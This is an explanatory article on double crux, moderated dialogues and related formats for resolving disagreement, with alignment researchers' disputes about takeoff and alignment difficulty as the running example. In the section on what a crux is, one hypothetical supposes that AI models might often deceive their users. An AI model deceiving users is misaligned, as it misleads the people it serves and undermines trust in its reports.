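# Double crux, dialogues and moderated debates in AI alignment

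## Why alignment researchers wanted better ways to disagree

Double crux is a technique in which two people who disagree look for an underlying disagreement that would change one of their minds about the original question, whichever way it was resolved. AI alignment researchers have tried it on their own disagreements, along with other formats such as published lists of key beliefs, moderated written conversations, bets, debates before an audience, and joint research projects between opponents. Success can mean different things, since two people may come to understand each other's position without finding the source of their disagreement, or find it without either changing their mind.

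### The alignment problem and two disputes about it

The alignment problem is how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Developers train modern systems on data and feedback rather than programming their goals directly. Because they judge a trained system by its behaviour, they cannot be sure how it will act in situations the training did not cover.

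Researchers disagree about how difficult alignment is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the field's best-known pessimist, wrote in April 2022 that humanity was not going to solve the problem "or even try very hard", in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke (Kraus, 2025). Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and others were markedly less pessimistic when they debated him in 2021. Part of the disagreement is about what happens as AI systems become more capable. A system's skills may carry over to new situations while its good behaviour does not, and according to MIRI's summary, the exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky was mainly about why this might happen.

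The other recurring dispute is about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, which is called "hard" if it is sudden and "soft" if it is gradual. On Yudkowsky's hard-takeoff view, as MIRI summarises it, nobody yet knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or could predict what path would lead to it or how far away it was. Once someone worked out how to build it, AGI would probably come as a surprise and very quickly gain capabilities that could save or destroy the world. Christiano defended the soft view, on which each generation of systems improves moderately on the last, so people live with weaker versions of a dangerous capability before they meet the full one.

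One argument that AI will not stay at human level for long compares AI with evolution. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but MIRI points out that developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. This is a reason to doubt that AI will pause for long at the level of the best human scientists. It is a much weaker reason to expect AI to reach that level suddenly, and someone who believes in soft takeoff can accept it.

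A person's view on takeoff affects how difficult they expect alignment to be. If takeoff is soft, researchers can find failures in weak systems and correct them before the stakes rise. If takeoff is hard, they may have to succeed with the first system able to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

### The institutions and the people

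Three organisations recur in this history, and their staff and supporters overlap. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It says it was the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem, and it now believes the problem is not on track to be solved in time.

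LessWrong is a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. By 2015 its activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak. A full-time team relaunched it in late 2017 and became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. According to its *Mission* page, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012. In a fundraising post after CFAR's November 2025 workshop, Salamon wrote that about 1,900 people had attended one of its longer programmes, and that most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way, she wrote. This partly explains how a classroom exercise on disagreement reached alignment researchers.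 After about five years of hibernation, CFAR announced new workshops in September 2025 and asked people to call it "A Center", to avoid presenting itself as the only authority on rationality.

Nate Soares works with Yudkowsky at MIRI and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him. The introduction to the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of published chat logs, lists Christiano at ARC (the Alignment Research Center), Shah at DeepMind and Richard Ngo at OpenAI. Duncan Sabien wrote the double-crux chapter of CFAR's handbook. Eli Tyre, a CFAR instructor, was the main developer of the class that prepares students for double crux.

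### Credences, updating and operationalising

People in this field usually state their opinions as credences, which are the probabilities they assign to claims. Updating means changing a credence in response to evidence or argument, and operationalising a claim means restating it so that an observation or test could settle it.

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about whether a new railway will be late. They operationalise "late" as having carried no paying passenger by 31 December. Ana's prior, the probability she starts from, is 70 per cent, and Ben's is 30 per cent. Then the signalling contractor misses a deadline, which both think is three times as likely if the line will be late as if it won't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating, each of them multiplies their odds by three. Ana's odds go from 7:3 to 21:3, and Ben's go from 3:7 to 9:7. Their posteriors, the probabilities after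 updating, are therefore about 88 per cent for Ana and 56 per cent for Ben. Both have responded correctly to the same news, but they still disagree because their priors were different.

Vague words can hide a disagreement or create the appearance of one. In *Double Crux*, Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA officer in the 1950s, whose analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. When they were asked what probability they meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. "Takeoff will be fast" is similarly vague unless the speaker specifies how fast, and by what measure.

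### Aumann's agreement theorem

Ana and Ben still disagree at the end of the railway example because their priors differ. If they had the same priors, a theorem in economics would make a lasting disagreement much harder to explain. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition, because both people must know the fact, each must know that the other knows it, and so on without end. The usual reading also requires common knowledge that both are honest and rational.

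To prove this, let M be the set of situations that their common knowledge leaves open, and let A be the event in question. Ana's posterior must be the same number, a, in every situation in M, or it would not be common knowledge. Her probability for A given only M is therefore a. By the same reasoning, Ben's probability for A given only M is his posterior, b. They share a prior, so they must assign A the same probability given M, and a = b.

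Two people can know each other's credences without those credences being common knowledge, as a game with four cards shows. Someone draws one card at random from a pack numbered 1 to 4, and the question is whether it is an end card (1 or 4). Ana learns whether the card is in the low half (1 or 2) or the high half (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows what kind of information the other gets. Suppose the card is the 1. Ana's credence is then 1/2, and Ben's is 1/3 because he has ruled out the 4. Each can work out the other's credence. But Ben cannot exclude the 3, and if the card were the 3, Ana would think that Ben might have seen the 4 and be certain. So Ben does not know that Ana knows his credence, and the theorem does not yet apply.

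Ben says "one third", and from this Ana learns that the card is not the 4. She then says "one half". If the card were the 3, she would have known and said "zero", so Ben rules out the 3 and changes his answer to one half. They have reached agreement by sharing their opinions, without giving any reasons.

Later work made this look less like a curiosity. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) describes a result by the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis that such an exchange always ends in agreement if there are finitely many possible situations. Aaronson, a computer scientist, found that two people with a shared prior come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. He had suspected that agreement would take impossibly long for people who know a great deal, but this number doesn't depend on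 how much they know. Agreement to within ten percentage points nine times in ten takes some fixed multiple of 1,000 messages.

### Why disagreement came to look like a fault

Aaronson gave that account in a talk at SPARC, a summer programme in applied rationality for high-school students, and mentioned Christiano as a former student. The theorem was already familiar in these circles. Yudkowsky wrote in *Is That Your True Rejection?* that he and the economist Robin Hanson both believed that two rationalists should not agree to disagree, and that if they knowingly did so, something must be very wrong. CFAR's handbook lists the theorem among the ideas behind double crux.

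The mathematics also implies that neither party should be able to predict which side of their own latest opinion the other's next opinion will fall on, because a rational person who expects the next argument to push them towards a view should move towards it now. Real arguments don't work this way. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) give the example of John and Mary, who glimpse the same speeding car. John says it is six years old, Mary says three, and Mary can predict that John's next guess will still be above three. If she is rational, that suggests John is not making full use of what her opinion tells him. The alignment field did badly on the same test, since anyone who had followed Yudkowsky and Christiano for a while could have guessed which of them would be more pessimistic after one more exchange.

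Cowen and Hanson find that most of Aumann's assumptions can be loosened. People need not be perfectly sure of each other's opinions, or free of bias, so long as some part of them can recognise and correct for it. Only the common prior is essential. They suggest that different priors might come from people's genes. Human DNA has no room for detailed opinions on every topic, but it could hold a general tendency to believe that one reasons better than other people. They cite a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Combined with the accidents of how each person first met a subject, this tendency could produce disagreements indefinitely. Since people condemn self-favouring beliefs in others, Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements "dishonest", meaning that the parties break standards they profess, usually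 without noticing.

Cowen and Hanson also observed that people who had learned the theory still disagreed as often as before. If that is right, knowing the theorem does not reduce disagreement, and anyone who wants to reduce it needs a procedure.

### Why the conditions fail between real people

There is a good case that the diagnosis was too harsh. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the assumption of identical priors problematic. They also note that the obstacles to sharing data make it hard for a group to establish everyone's honest credence as common knowledge. Both points apply fairly strongly to AI takeoff. There are no past cases from which to estimate how fast AI will pass human level, so estimates depend heavily on each person's prior.

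The philosopher Harvey Lederman goes further in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifying four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't state. Two of them are that both people commonly know which prior they share and that they commonly know they both update in the standard way. Lederman weakens each assumption and constructs cases in which people with the same prior, and common knowledge of each other's credences, still differ. He has in mind scientists who have argued in print for decades and jurors after a long trial, whom it seems wrong to call irrational. His models show that blameless disagreement is possible, but not how common it is in everyday life, so the self-flattery that Cowen and Hanson suspect could still explain many cases.

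Experimental evidence points to a more practical obstacle. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) gave subjects enough information to reach agreement, but disagreement persisted. Subjects discounted information they had to infer from other people's actions, but not information they saw directly. Ben, in the card game, instead treats Ana's "one half" as if he had seen her evidence himself. A laboratory task is very different from a dispute over AI, but the finding suggests that people who want to converge should show each other their evidence and reasoning, not only their conclusions.

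Yudkowsky expects that when a disagreement outlasts the first exchange, its true sources are hard to communicate or hard to expose. His examples include unusual technical knowledge, intuitions that are hard to put into words, habits of thought absorbed from a profession, and the fear of having an old mistake disproved. The reasons a person gives may then have little to do with why they hold their view, so refuting those reasons wouldn't change their mind.

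### The formats compared

Each format below tries to bring more of that hidden material into the open or to settle the question without it. The formats have different standards of success. Sabien considers a double crux successful when both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the "if". He also acknowledges that CFAR's extension of Aumann's idea to all kinds of disagreements rests on informal theories and hasn't been formally studied. The moderated conversations of 2021 began with Ngo and Yudkowsky typing to each other on Discord, a chat service, while Soares moderated. Ngo and Soares kept running summaries, and MIRI later published the logs almost unedited. In the table, "facilitator" means a third person who keeps the conversation on its question and restates each side's view. "Crux" there means a belief that would change your mind about the disputed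 question if you changed your mind about the belief.

| Format | Who takes part | Facilitator | Audience | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double crux | Two people who disagree | Optional | None needed | Both accept the same if-then statements |
| Published list of cruxes | One author or a small group | No | Readers | Readers can locate where they part from others |
| Moderated written conversation | Two main speakers, with others joining | Yes | Readers, afterwards | Each side can state the other's view and the point at issue |
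| Bet | Two people with different credences | No, though a judge may help | Anyone who sees the terms | A later event settles the operationalised claim |
| LessWrong dialogue | A few invited writers | Usually no | Readers | The writers clarify their views and where they differ |
| Debate before an audience | Speakers for two sides | A moderator | Listeners, live or recorded | Listeners understand the case better or change their votes |
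| Adversarial collaboration | Opponents working on a joint project | Often | Readers of the results | Opponents agree on questions or tests that bear on the dispute |

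## What a double crux is and how to look for one

CFAR taught double crux at its workshops before anyone had published a formal account of it. Sabien posted one on LessWrong in January 2017, which CFAR also published on its own site and later revised into a chapter of its handbook. At the time, Sabien thought the concept was fairly settled but the procedure was still changing. The definition has needed little change since then, but CFAR's instructors have reworked the procedure and programmers have tried to automate it.

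### Sabien's definition

Suppose one person believes a claim A and their partner believes that A is false. A second claim, B, is a double crux for them if it meets three conditions:

- They disagree about B too. The person who believes A also believes B, and the person who rejects A also rejects B.
- B is a crux for the believer, who would give up A on learning that B was false.
- B is a crux for the sceptic, who would accept A on learning that B was true.

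In Sabien's example, two people disagree about A, the claim that middle-school students should wear uniforms. B might be the claim that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge each other by their clothes. Two people who find such a B agree that A is true if B is true, and false if B is false.

### Why B can differ from A

In formal logic, that pair of conditionals would make A and B equivalent, so B could hardly explain why anyone believes A. The conditionals in a double crux are weaker and describe only how two particular people would revise their beliefs, given everything else they both take for granted.

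LessWrong's page on the technique gives the example of two people who disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake, because one thinks there are crocodiles in the water and the other doesn't. A lake without crocodiles could still be unsafe because of a dangerous current, but whether there are crocodiles is a double crux for these two people because neither of them is worried about the current.

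The definition allows B to be equivalent to A, since every claim is trivially a crux for itself. Sabien therefore recommends looking for a B that is more concrete, better defined and easier to find out about than A. This can be hard to judge. In a comment on Tyre's *The Basic Double Crux pattern* (2020), a reader named Mark described a conversation about whether advertising is bad on balance. The pair found a crux in how bad the harmful parts of advertising are, but to Mark it felt like a step "sideways" because it more or less restated the original question. Mark thought it would have helped to find several cruxes and continue with the most substantive one.

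Another reader of the same post pointed out that a crux need not be the reason for a belief. Someone might believe for theoretical reasons that alignment is hard, and therefore expect today's AI models to deceive their users often. If the models turned out to be honest, this person should become less sure that alignment is hard, so the models' honesty is a crux. But nobody would have answered their theoretical reasons, so they would probably end up confused, whereas someone whose original reason has been refuted knows why they changed their mind.

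### The definition in probabilities

The if-then version treats beliefs as simply on or off. With credences, it is possible to say how much of a disagreement a crux accounts for. Write P(A|B) for the probability a person gives to A on the supposition that B is true. Their overall credence in A is then an average over the two possibilities for B:

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B)

Let A be the claim that developers will succeed in aligning the first AI system able to cause an existential catastrophe. Let B be the claim that the important kinds of failure will show up in weaker systems at least two years earlier, as a believer in soft takeoff might expect. Ana and Ben, from the railway example, agree about how B bears on A. Both put A at 0.9 if B is true and at 0.1 if B is false. But Ana's credence in B is 0.875 and Ben's is 0.125, so they disagree about A:

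- Ana: 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8
- Ben: 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.2

Their disagreement about A comes entirely from their disagreement about B. When two people share both conditional probabilities, the gap between them on A is the gap on B (here 0.75) multiplied by the difference B makes to the probability of A (here 0.8), which gives 0.6. If they could settle B, they would both move to 0.9 or both to 0.1 on A. Each also expects to be proved right about B, at odds of seven to one, so both have some reason to investigate it.

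Evidence that doesn't settle B helps less. Suppose they see evidence that is three times as likely if B is true as if B is false, and that bears on A only through B. Ana moves to 0.86 and Ben to 0.34, but most of the gap between them remains.

The arithmetic also shows why the definition uses the case each person thinks is false. Given Ana's credences of 0.875 in B and 0.8 in A, her P(A|B) has to be at least 0.77, whatever she would think about A if B were false. Asking her "If B is true, do you believe A?" therefore reveals very little. Asking what she would think about A if B were false is much more informative, because her answer could be almost anything.

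### When the conditional probabilities differ

Now suppose Ana and Ben each keep their earlier credences in A and B but disagree about how the two are connected. Ana's credence in A is 0.85 if B is true and 0.45 if B is false. Ben's are 0.55 and 0.15.

| How B bears on A | Before B is settled | If B is true | If B is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben agree | Ana 0.8, Ben 0.2 | Ana 0.9, Ben 0.9 | Ana 0.1, Ben 0.1 |
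| Ana and Ben differ | Ana 0.8, Ben 0.2 | Ana 0.85, Ben 0.55 | Ana 0.45, Ben 0.15 |
| B matters only to Ana | Ana 0.8, Ben 0.2 | Ana 0.9, Ben 0.2 | Ana 0.1, Ben 0.2 |

When they differ in this way, B still passes Sabien's test, because whoever is wrong about B would cross even odds on A. But half of the original gap remains whether B is true or false. If B were true, Ana and Ben would still disagree about a plan that makes sense only when A is at least 70 per cent likely. Ben's 0.55 suggests he suspects that developers would foresee the failures and still not fix them. Settling B would not resolve that separate disagreement.

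If B matters only to Ana, settling it can drive her and Ben further apart. If they learned that B is true, Ana would move up to 0.9 and Ben would stay at 0.2. Sabien still thinks it is fine to work on one person's cruxes when the other can't find any.

Some people have no single crux. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre describes "conjunctive" cruxes, where a person would change their mind about a claim only if they changed it about two other things together. Sabien mentions someone with eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would be enough, and advises them to say so and continue however seems best. Critics have argued that many real disputes are like this and contain no double crux.

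### What the participants need

In the essay for CFAR, Sabien lists four prerequisites. One is epistemic humility, which means being ready to think you might be the one who is wrong and to imagine what the world would be like if you were. Another is good faith, the assumption that the other person's belief has causes and that you might believe much the same if you had had their experiences. Participants also need confidence that well-defined questions, such as how many grasshoppers are alive at this moment, have true answers even when nobody can find them out. Finally, they need curiosity about the truth, or just about how the other person sees things. CFAR gave lectures on humility and good faith, and relied largely on the atmosphere of its workshops for the other two.

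The belief in true answers fits poorly with Sabien's own example, because whether students *should* wear uniforms depends partly on what people value. Tyre plays this problem down. In Tyre's experience, disagreements rarely come down to fundamental values, and people can often treat a value like a belief because they could usually observe something that would change it.

In the handbook, Sabien defends assuming good faith with the example of a bag of marbles, 70 per cent of them black. If you guess the colour of each marble before seeing it, you do best by guessing black every time, which makes you right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent if you guess white at random three times in ten. Likewise, if most people are honest, you will misjudge the fewest by assuming that each one is, unless you have clear evidence otherwise. This argument is reasonable as long as the two mistakes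 are about equally harmful, but it is weaker where trusting one manipulative person would do more damage than doubting several honest ones.

Sabien distinguishes a strong version of double crux, in which both people know the technique and have agreed to use it, from a weak version, in which only one of them does. The weak version is riskier because a proposal to discuss the underlying reasons for their beliefs can sound like a trap to someone who is already angry. Sabien advises approaching them with the question "What do you see that I don't?" and being the first to explain your own beliefs and what would change them.

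There is also a version for three people, in which whoever is saying least at the moment tries to work out what each of the other two means and where they are talking past each other. When this person offers a translation, they usually become more central to the conversation, and someone else takes over as translator. This is different from having three people look for one crux that they all share, which Tyre considers infeasible. For a three-way dispute, Tyre would have two of them double crux first, and then have one of those two double crux with the third.

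### The five steps

The CFAR handbook's procedure has five steps: find a disagreement, operationalise it, seek double cruxes, "resonate", and repeat. The disagreement can be just a difference in confidence, such as when one person thinks a claim is 60 per cent likely and the other thinks 90 per cent.

The pair operationalise the disagreement by defining their terms and choosing a specific case. They might discuss whether someone should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday, rather than whether that person should be more outgoing. Where possible, they also compare actions. For example, deciding how to split the next $10,000 between research and advertising is easier than saying which matters more. Many disagreements disappear at this point, and Sabien considers that a success.

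Small differences in the wording of a crux can matter a great deal. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write cruxes for questions on a prediction market, including whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by 31 December. One model asked whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another asked whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The market moved substantially when the police arrested two suspects on 25 October, but hardly at all when the suspects were charged four days later, because traders already expected the charges.

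The next step is to look for double cruxes. Both people can list their cruxes separately and compare lists, or they can work together by making claims and saying what would change their minds. Sabien thinks it helps to write your own list before hearing the other person's. If you can't say why you believe something, you can describe how you expect the world to be better if your side gets its way, and notice which parts matter to you. You can also say a bold claim aloud, such as that uniforms would halve bullying, and see whether you believe it. Sabien admitted that this was the weakest part of CFAR's teaching in 2017.

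Looking for a double crux runs against the habits people bring to an argument. Someone trying to win has a reason to hide the structure of their beliefs, perhaps by burying the true crux in a long list of supporting points. Their opponent then wastes time refuting the ones that don't matter. Each person knows their own beliefs far better than the other does, so both save effort by saying which points would change their mind.

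Participants can only draw on what they already know. One reader of the handbook chapter described a discussion among people with no medical training about whether a surgeon was operating correctly. They tried to think of a testable crux, when they would have done better to open a textbook or ask a specialist. Sabien mentions research and experiments as sources, but says much more about introspection.

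"Resonating" means imagining each side of the double crux as if it were true, and checking for any unspoken hesitation about the if-then statement. In the example above, this checks the conditional probabilities. Ana might say that her probability for A would fall to 0.1 if B were false. Then she pictures the dangerous system arriving with no warning from weaker ones, and realises that she would still be at 0.45, because she trusts the developers more than she had noticed. Sabien acknowledges that people sometimes settle B definitively and find that their belief in A hasn't moved. Resonating may reveal this to them before they do the research.

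The pair repeat the process by treating B as the new disputed claim and looking for a claim C beneath it, until they reach something they can look up or test. Each uncertain link weakens the chain, so a long chain can support a confident opinion only if its links are close to certain. Suppose C bears on B exactly as B bears on A, and is relevant to A only through B. Learning that C is true would then put A at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and learning that it is false would put A at 0.18. For Ana to have a credence of 0.8 in A, she would have to be about 97 per cent sure of C. With a third link of the same strength, even certainty about the claim at the bottom would bring A only to about 0.76, which is below her 0.8.

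### What counts as winning

Sabien counts it as victory when two people share if-then statements, which amount to a shared causal model of the world. By this standard Ana and Ben have won once they discover that they share the figures 0.9 and 0.1, even though they are still at 0.8 and 0.2. Sabien reasons that they have stopped agreeing to disagree and can now check the evidence.

Sabien also counts it as progress if the pair run out of time before finding a double crux, because they will understand each other better than if they had given up at the start. That may well be true, but if nearly every outcome counts as progress, we can't use people's reports of progress to judge whether double crux works better than any other long and patient conversation.

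### How Tyre changed the procedure

Sabien had noticed that some people experience their own position as fundamental and impossible to break down further. Tyre's preparatory class, "Finding Cruxes", gave students concrete ways to examine the structure of their beliefs. Even so, Tyre doubted that most participants learned to identify double cruxes from the main class, which lasted 55 to 70 minutes, and thought its most important effect was to spread the concept of a crux. Tyre needed about three hours to teach one person the basic knack.

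Tyre also stopped endorsing the five steps as a way to steer a conversation, and saw them as an early attempt to describe what helps. In Tyre's experience, you usually find a double crux by checking whether a point the other person has just made is a crux for you, and seldom by comparing lists the two of you wrote separately.

*The Basic Double Crux pattern* turns that check into four moves for a facilitator. Tyre illustrates them with a deliberately silly dispute in which Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea, because she believes it causes cancer, and Alex thinks more people should.

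| Facilitator's move | Question in the tea example | Convenient answer | What the answer establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that you understood the point | Barbra, you think tea causes cancer? | Yes | B is "tea causes cancer" |
| Check whether it is a crux for the first person | Barbra, if it didn't, would tea be fine? | Yes | Barbra would give up her view if B were false |
| Ask whether the second person believes it | Alex, do you think tea causes cancer? | No | They disagree about B |
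| Check whether it is a crux for the second person | Alex, if it did, would you change your mind? | Yes | Alex would give up his view if B were true |

The facilitator writes down the double crux, and the group starts again with "tea causes cancer" as the disputed claim. Tyre warns that real conversations rarely produce four convenient answers in a row. If Barbra would still object to tea that didn't cause cancer, her real reason is something else. If Alex agrees that tea causes cancer, they disagree about whether that is a good enough reason to avoid it. If he would recommend tea even if it caused cancer, the claim is a crux only for Barbra.

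The moves also take much longer than the example suggests, and a single one can take fifteen minutes. People tend to talk around their main point for several paragraphs, and the facilitator has to find a short statement of it that they enthusiastically accept. Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours and spends most of that time dealing with defensiveness and translating between two people's ways of thinking.

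Crux-checking is also difficult because it requires people to entertain a hypothetical they think is false. One commenter doubted that anyone can do this with a core belief, saying that most people, when asked what they would think if vaccines caused autism, just repeat that vaccines don't. A second commenter suggested replacing tea with AGI and cancer with existential risk, to see whether the community's own members would do any better. Tyre partly agreed, saying that crux-checking gets harder as people become upset, and also when it is done in public, because "that would be a crux for me" can sound to a casual listener like endorsing the claim.

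Reluctance to answer can be informative, though. Tyre once asked someone whether they would feel differently about the Black Lives Matter protests if the leaders were wrong about how to bring about social change. The conversation kept moving to other topics. When Tyre pointed this out, the two of them worked out that the other person saw the protests partly as a strategy and partly as an expression of pain. A mistaken strategy would have undermined only part of that person's support, so whether the strategy was right was not a crux. Tyre saw the protests differently afterward.

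Tyre estimates that about 60 per cent of the power of double crux comes from operationalising or being specific, and that about half of all disagreements disappear once people do this. These figures are impressions, though Tyre reports having taught the technique more than anyone else at CFAR. If they are roughly right, people could get more than half of the benefit without finding a double crux. Tyre still thinks the full structure is worth having, and finds it "like magic" when a pair follow a chain of double cruxes to the bottom, resolve the disagreement there and work their way back up to find that one of them has changed their mind.

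Tyre's ideal case for double crux is two people with strong intuitions who have to make a practical decision together. Alignment researchers who disagree often have no such decision to make. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, could each pursue their own research whether or not they ever agreed about takeoff.

### Software that looks for cruxes

Facilitators are scarce outside rationality workshops, so a small group built a chatbot to act as one. They developed it during a 2023 residency run by Epistea, with advice from Tyre, and released it in January 2024 with the post *Announcing the Double Crux Bot*. Two people on Slack or Discord typed a command with their names, and the bot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT, facilitated their discussion. Its developers used a looser definition than Sabien's, counting a claim as a crux if it would either reverse a person's belief or greatly change their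 confidence in it.

In the developers' example, two colleagues disagree about whether their organisation needs a code of conduct, and the bot might help them find that their double crux is whether such a policy works without enforcement. The developers considered the bot less useful for conflicts of interest, personal ethics, and "deeply technical or highly abstract topics". Most alignment disputes are both technical and abstract, so by the developers' assessment the bot would be less useful for them.

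The developers released the bot as an open beta, asked for feedback and published no evaluation. When a reader asked to see conversations that had gone well, the developers posted one about tea and one about biking. They shut down the hosted version in May 2025 and no longer maintain the bot, though the code is still public.

Favourable feedback would have been weak evidence that a crux-finding bot found cruxes, since people might like the bot even if it found none. According to *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), recent studies found that language models rarely improved consensus when they facilitated live deliberations, yet people widely preferred to have them.

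Later projects have also had very little testing. *Hackathon categories*, a list of ideas for a 2025 event on using AI to improve reasoning, proposed a "Crux Finder". A model would interview each person separately, summarise where they differ, and suggest what might be driving the difference. It would then ask both people to correct the summary, repeating this until the summary stopped changing. *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* reports that, at the event, Tilman Bayer used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to extract double cruxes from a weekly *New York Times* conversation between a conservative and a liberal columnist. Bayer hoped to track how the two columnists shifted over the years, but had checked the results only informally, with "vibe tests". The organisers commented that the project lacked a working demo and questioned whether double crux was important enough to have a broad reach.

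Some tools use "crux" differently. Weights & Biases' *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes an extension to Talk to the City, a program that summarises what many speakers have said about a topic. A language model writes a "crux claim" that divides the speakers as evenly as possible into those who agree and those who disagree. Such a claim meets only the first of Sabien's three conditions, because people can split evenly over a claim that wouldn't change anyone's mind about anything else.

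The most careful test so far concerns whether AI models can name their own cruxes. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast the same event several times, then collected the factual questions on which its written arguments took different sides. They also asked a model to predict these cruxes without seeing the arguments. They then pooled the two lists, grouped paraphrases together, and measured the share of groups that contained cruxes from both. For 59 college basketball games, the share was 13 per cent, compared with about 39 per cent if the lists had been interchangeable. For 15 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, it was 40 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for interchangeable lists.

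Vagueness explains only part of this. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific predictions, the gap on the basketball games shrank by about a third, but the lists didn't overlap any more than before. Extracting cruxes from one finished argument worked better than prediction, though on the basketball games it still missed many of the cruxes they found by comparing several arguments. Most of the runs used small models, so stronger models might do better.

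The result suggests that a crux finder should let both sides argue at length and then compare what they wrote, since a list requested at the start may leave out the points that matter. Tyre found something similar with people, who discover more double cruxes by reacting to each other's points than by comparing lists. Reber and colleagues did not test whether the cruxes they extracted help people make better forecasts.

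## The objection that double cruxes are rare

In October 2017, nine months after Sabien's essay appeared, Gregory Lewis posted a critique of double crux on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus. Lewis agreed that people should argue in good faith and be willing to change their minds. But he argued that thoughtful people who disagree about a difficult subject rarely have a double crux to find, so telling them to look for one adds nothing and may do harm. Several people from CFAR replied in the comments. Tyre broadly agreed but thought cruxes were more common than Lewis did.

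### Beliefs that rest on many considerations

Lewis assumes that a considered belief usually rests on many considerations, none of them decisive. His examples are his own views on whether MIRI does good work, whether God exists, and whether the top rate of tax in the UK should be higher. If someone persuaded him that the existence of evil is no evidence against God, he would expect to stay fairly sceptical for other reasons, and a believer who came to accept the argument from evil might likewise go on believing.

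The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence then add up. Suppose Ana starts at even odds on some claim A, which is a log-odds of zero, and knows of five independent considerations, each worth +0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. Her total is 2.5, a credence of 0.92. If she learns that one of the five is worthless, she drops to 2.0, a credence of 0.88. None of them is a crux for her, and she could lose four and still be at 0.62.

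Now suppose Ben thinks each of the five counts equally strongly *against* A, which puts him at 0.08. If they investigate one and Ana turns out to be right, Ben moves to 0.18. If she is right about a second, he moves to 0.38. He passes even odds only if she is right about a third one too. Research could settle their disagreement, but no single question would. Lewis concluded that double cruxes must be much rarer than cruxes, because both people need to have a crux, and it has to be the same one.

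Ana and Ben could cheat by bundling the five points into one claim. "At least three of the five favour A" meets Sabien's definition, because either of them would switch sides on learning they were wrong about it. A reader of Sabien's handbook chapter pointed out that people can nearly always construct a crux this way, but that it probably won't help, since they still have to investigate the separate points.

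Tyre replied that considerations are often less independent than they look. Tyre has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and experiments at school, but all of them would become irrelevant if Tyre turned out to be standing on the Moon. Two people can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about how fast an object will fall, because one assumes they are on Earth and the other assumes they are on the Moon. Neither mentions this assumption because each takes it for granted.

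In a more realistic example, one person wants to cut carbon emissions and another sees no point in it. The first explains how much damage global warming will do, and the second agrees with all of it. But the second person expects the damage to be so bad that only geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) could prevent it, so they think smaller measures are a waste of effort. Whether geoengineering is necessary could easily be a crux for both.

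This is a good answer to the log-odds example, which assumes that the considerations are independent. If all five of Ana's depended on one unstated assumption, losing it would take her from 0.92 back to 0.5. But Tyre accepted that sophisticated reasoners usually weigh many considerations, and claimed only that a single hidden one exists more often than you might think, especially when two people with similar goals are deciding what to do. Disputes about AI risk look more like the questions Lewis mostly wrote about, which are abstract and have divided experts for years. Forecasters who later measured near-term cruxes about AI risk found them weak.

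Sabien appealed to experience. CFAR had taught double crux to several hundred people at workshops, and to well over a thousand including short courses, and many were surprised by how often they could find one. Sabien agreed that the frequency mattered and said what would follow from different answers:

| Share of disagreements with a findable double crux | Sabien's attitude in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 40–70 per cent | Would value the technique highly |
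| 25–40 per cent | Would value it significantly, but not highly |
| 10–25 per cent | Would lean towards dropping it |
| Under 10 per cent | Would be confused |

A later estimate from CFAR's side falls in the bottom row. In the comments on Sabien's handbook chapter, a commenter speaking from CFAR's experience guessed that a belief has one main crux perhaps a third of the time. A reader calculated that both people would then have a main crux in about 10 per cent of disagreements, and that their cruxes would match in perhaps 5 per cent, which the commenter thought sounded about right. By then CFAR had moved towards what the commenter called "the spirit of double crux", which meant looking for your own cruxes, preferring concrete claims, and assuming that your partner has reasons. The commenter comes close to conceding Lewis's premise, though someone can accept it and still find the search for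 a double crux worthwhile.

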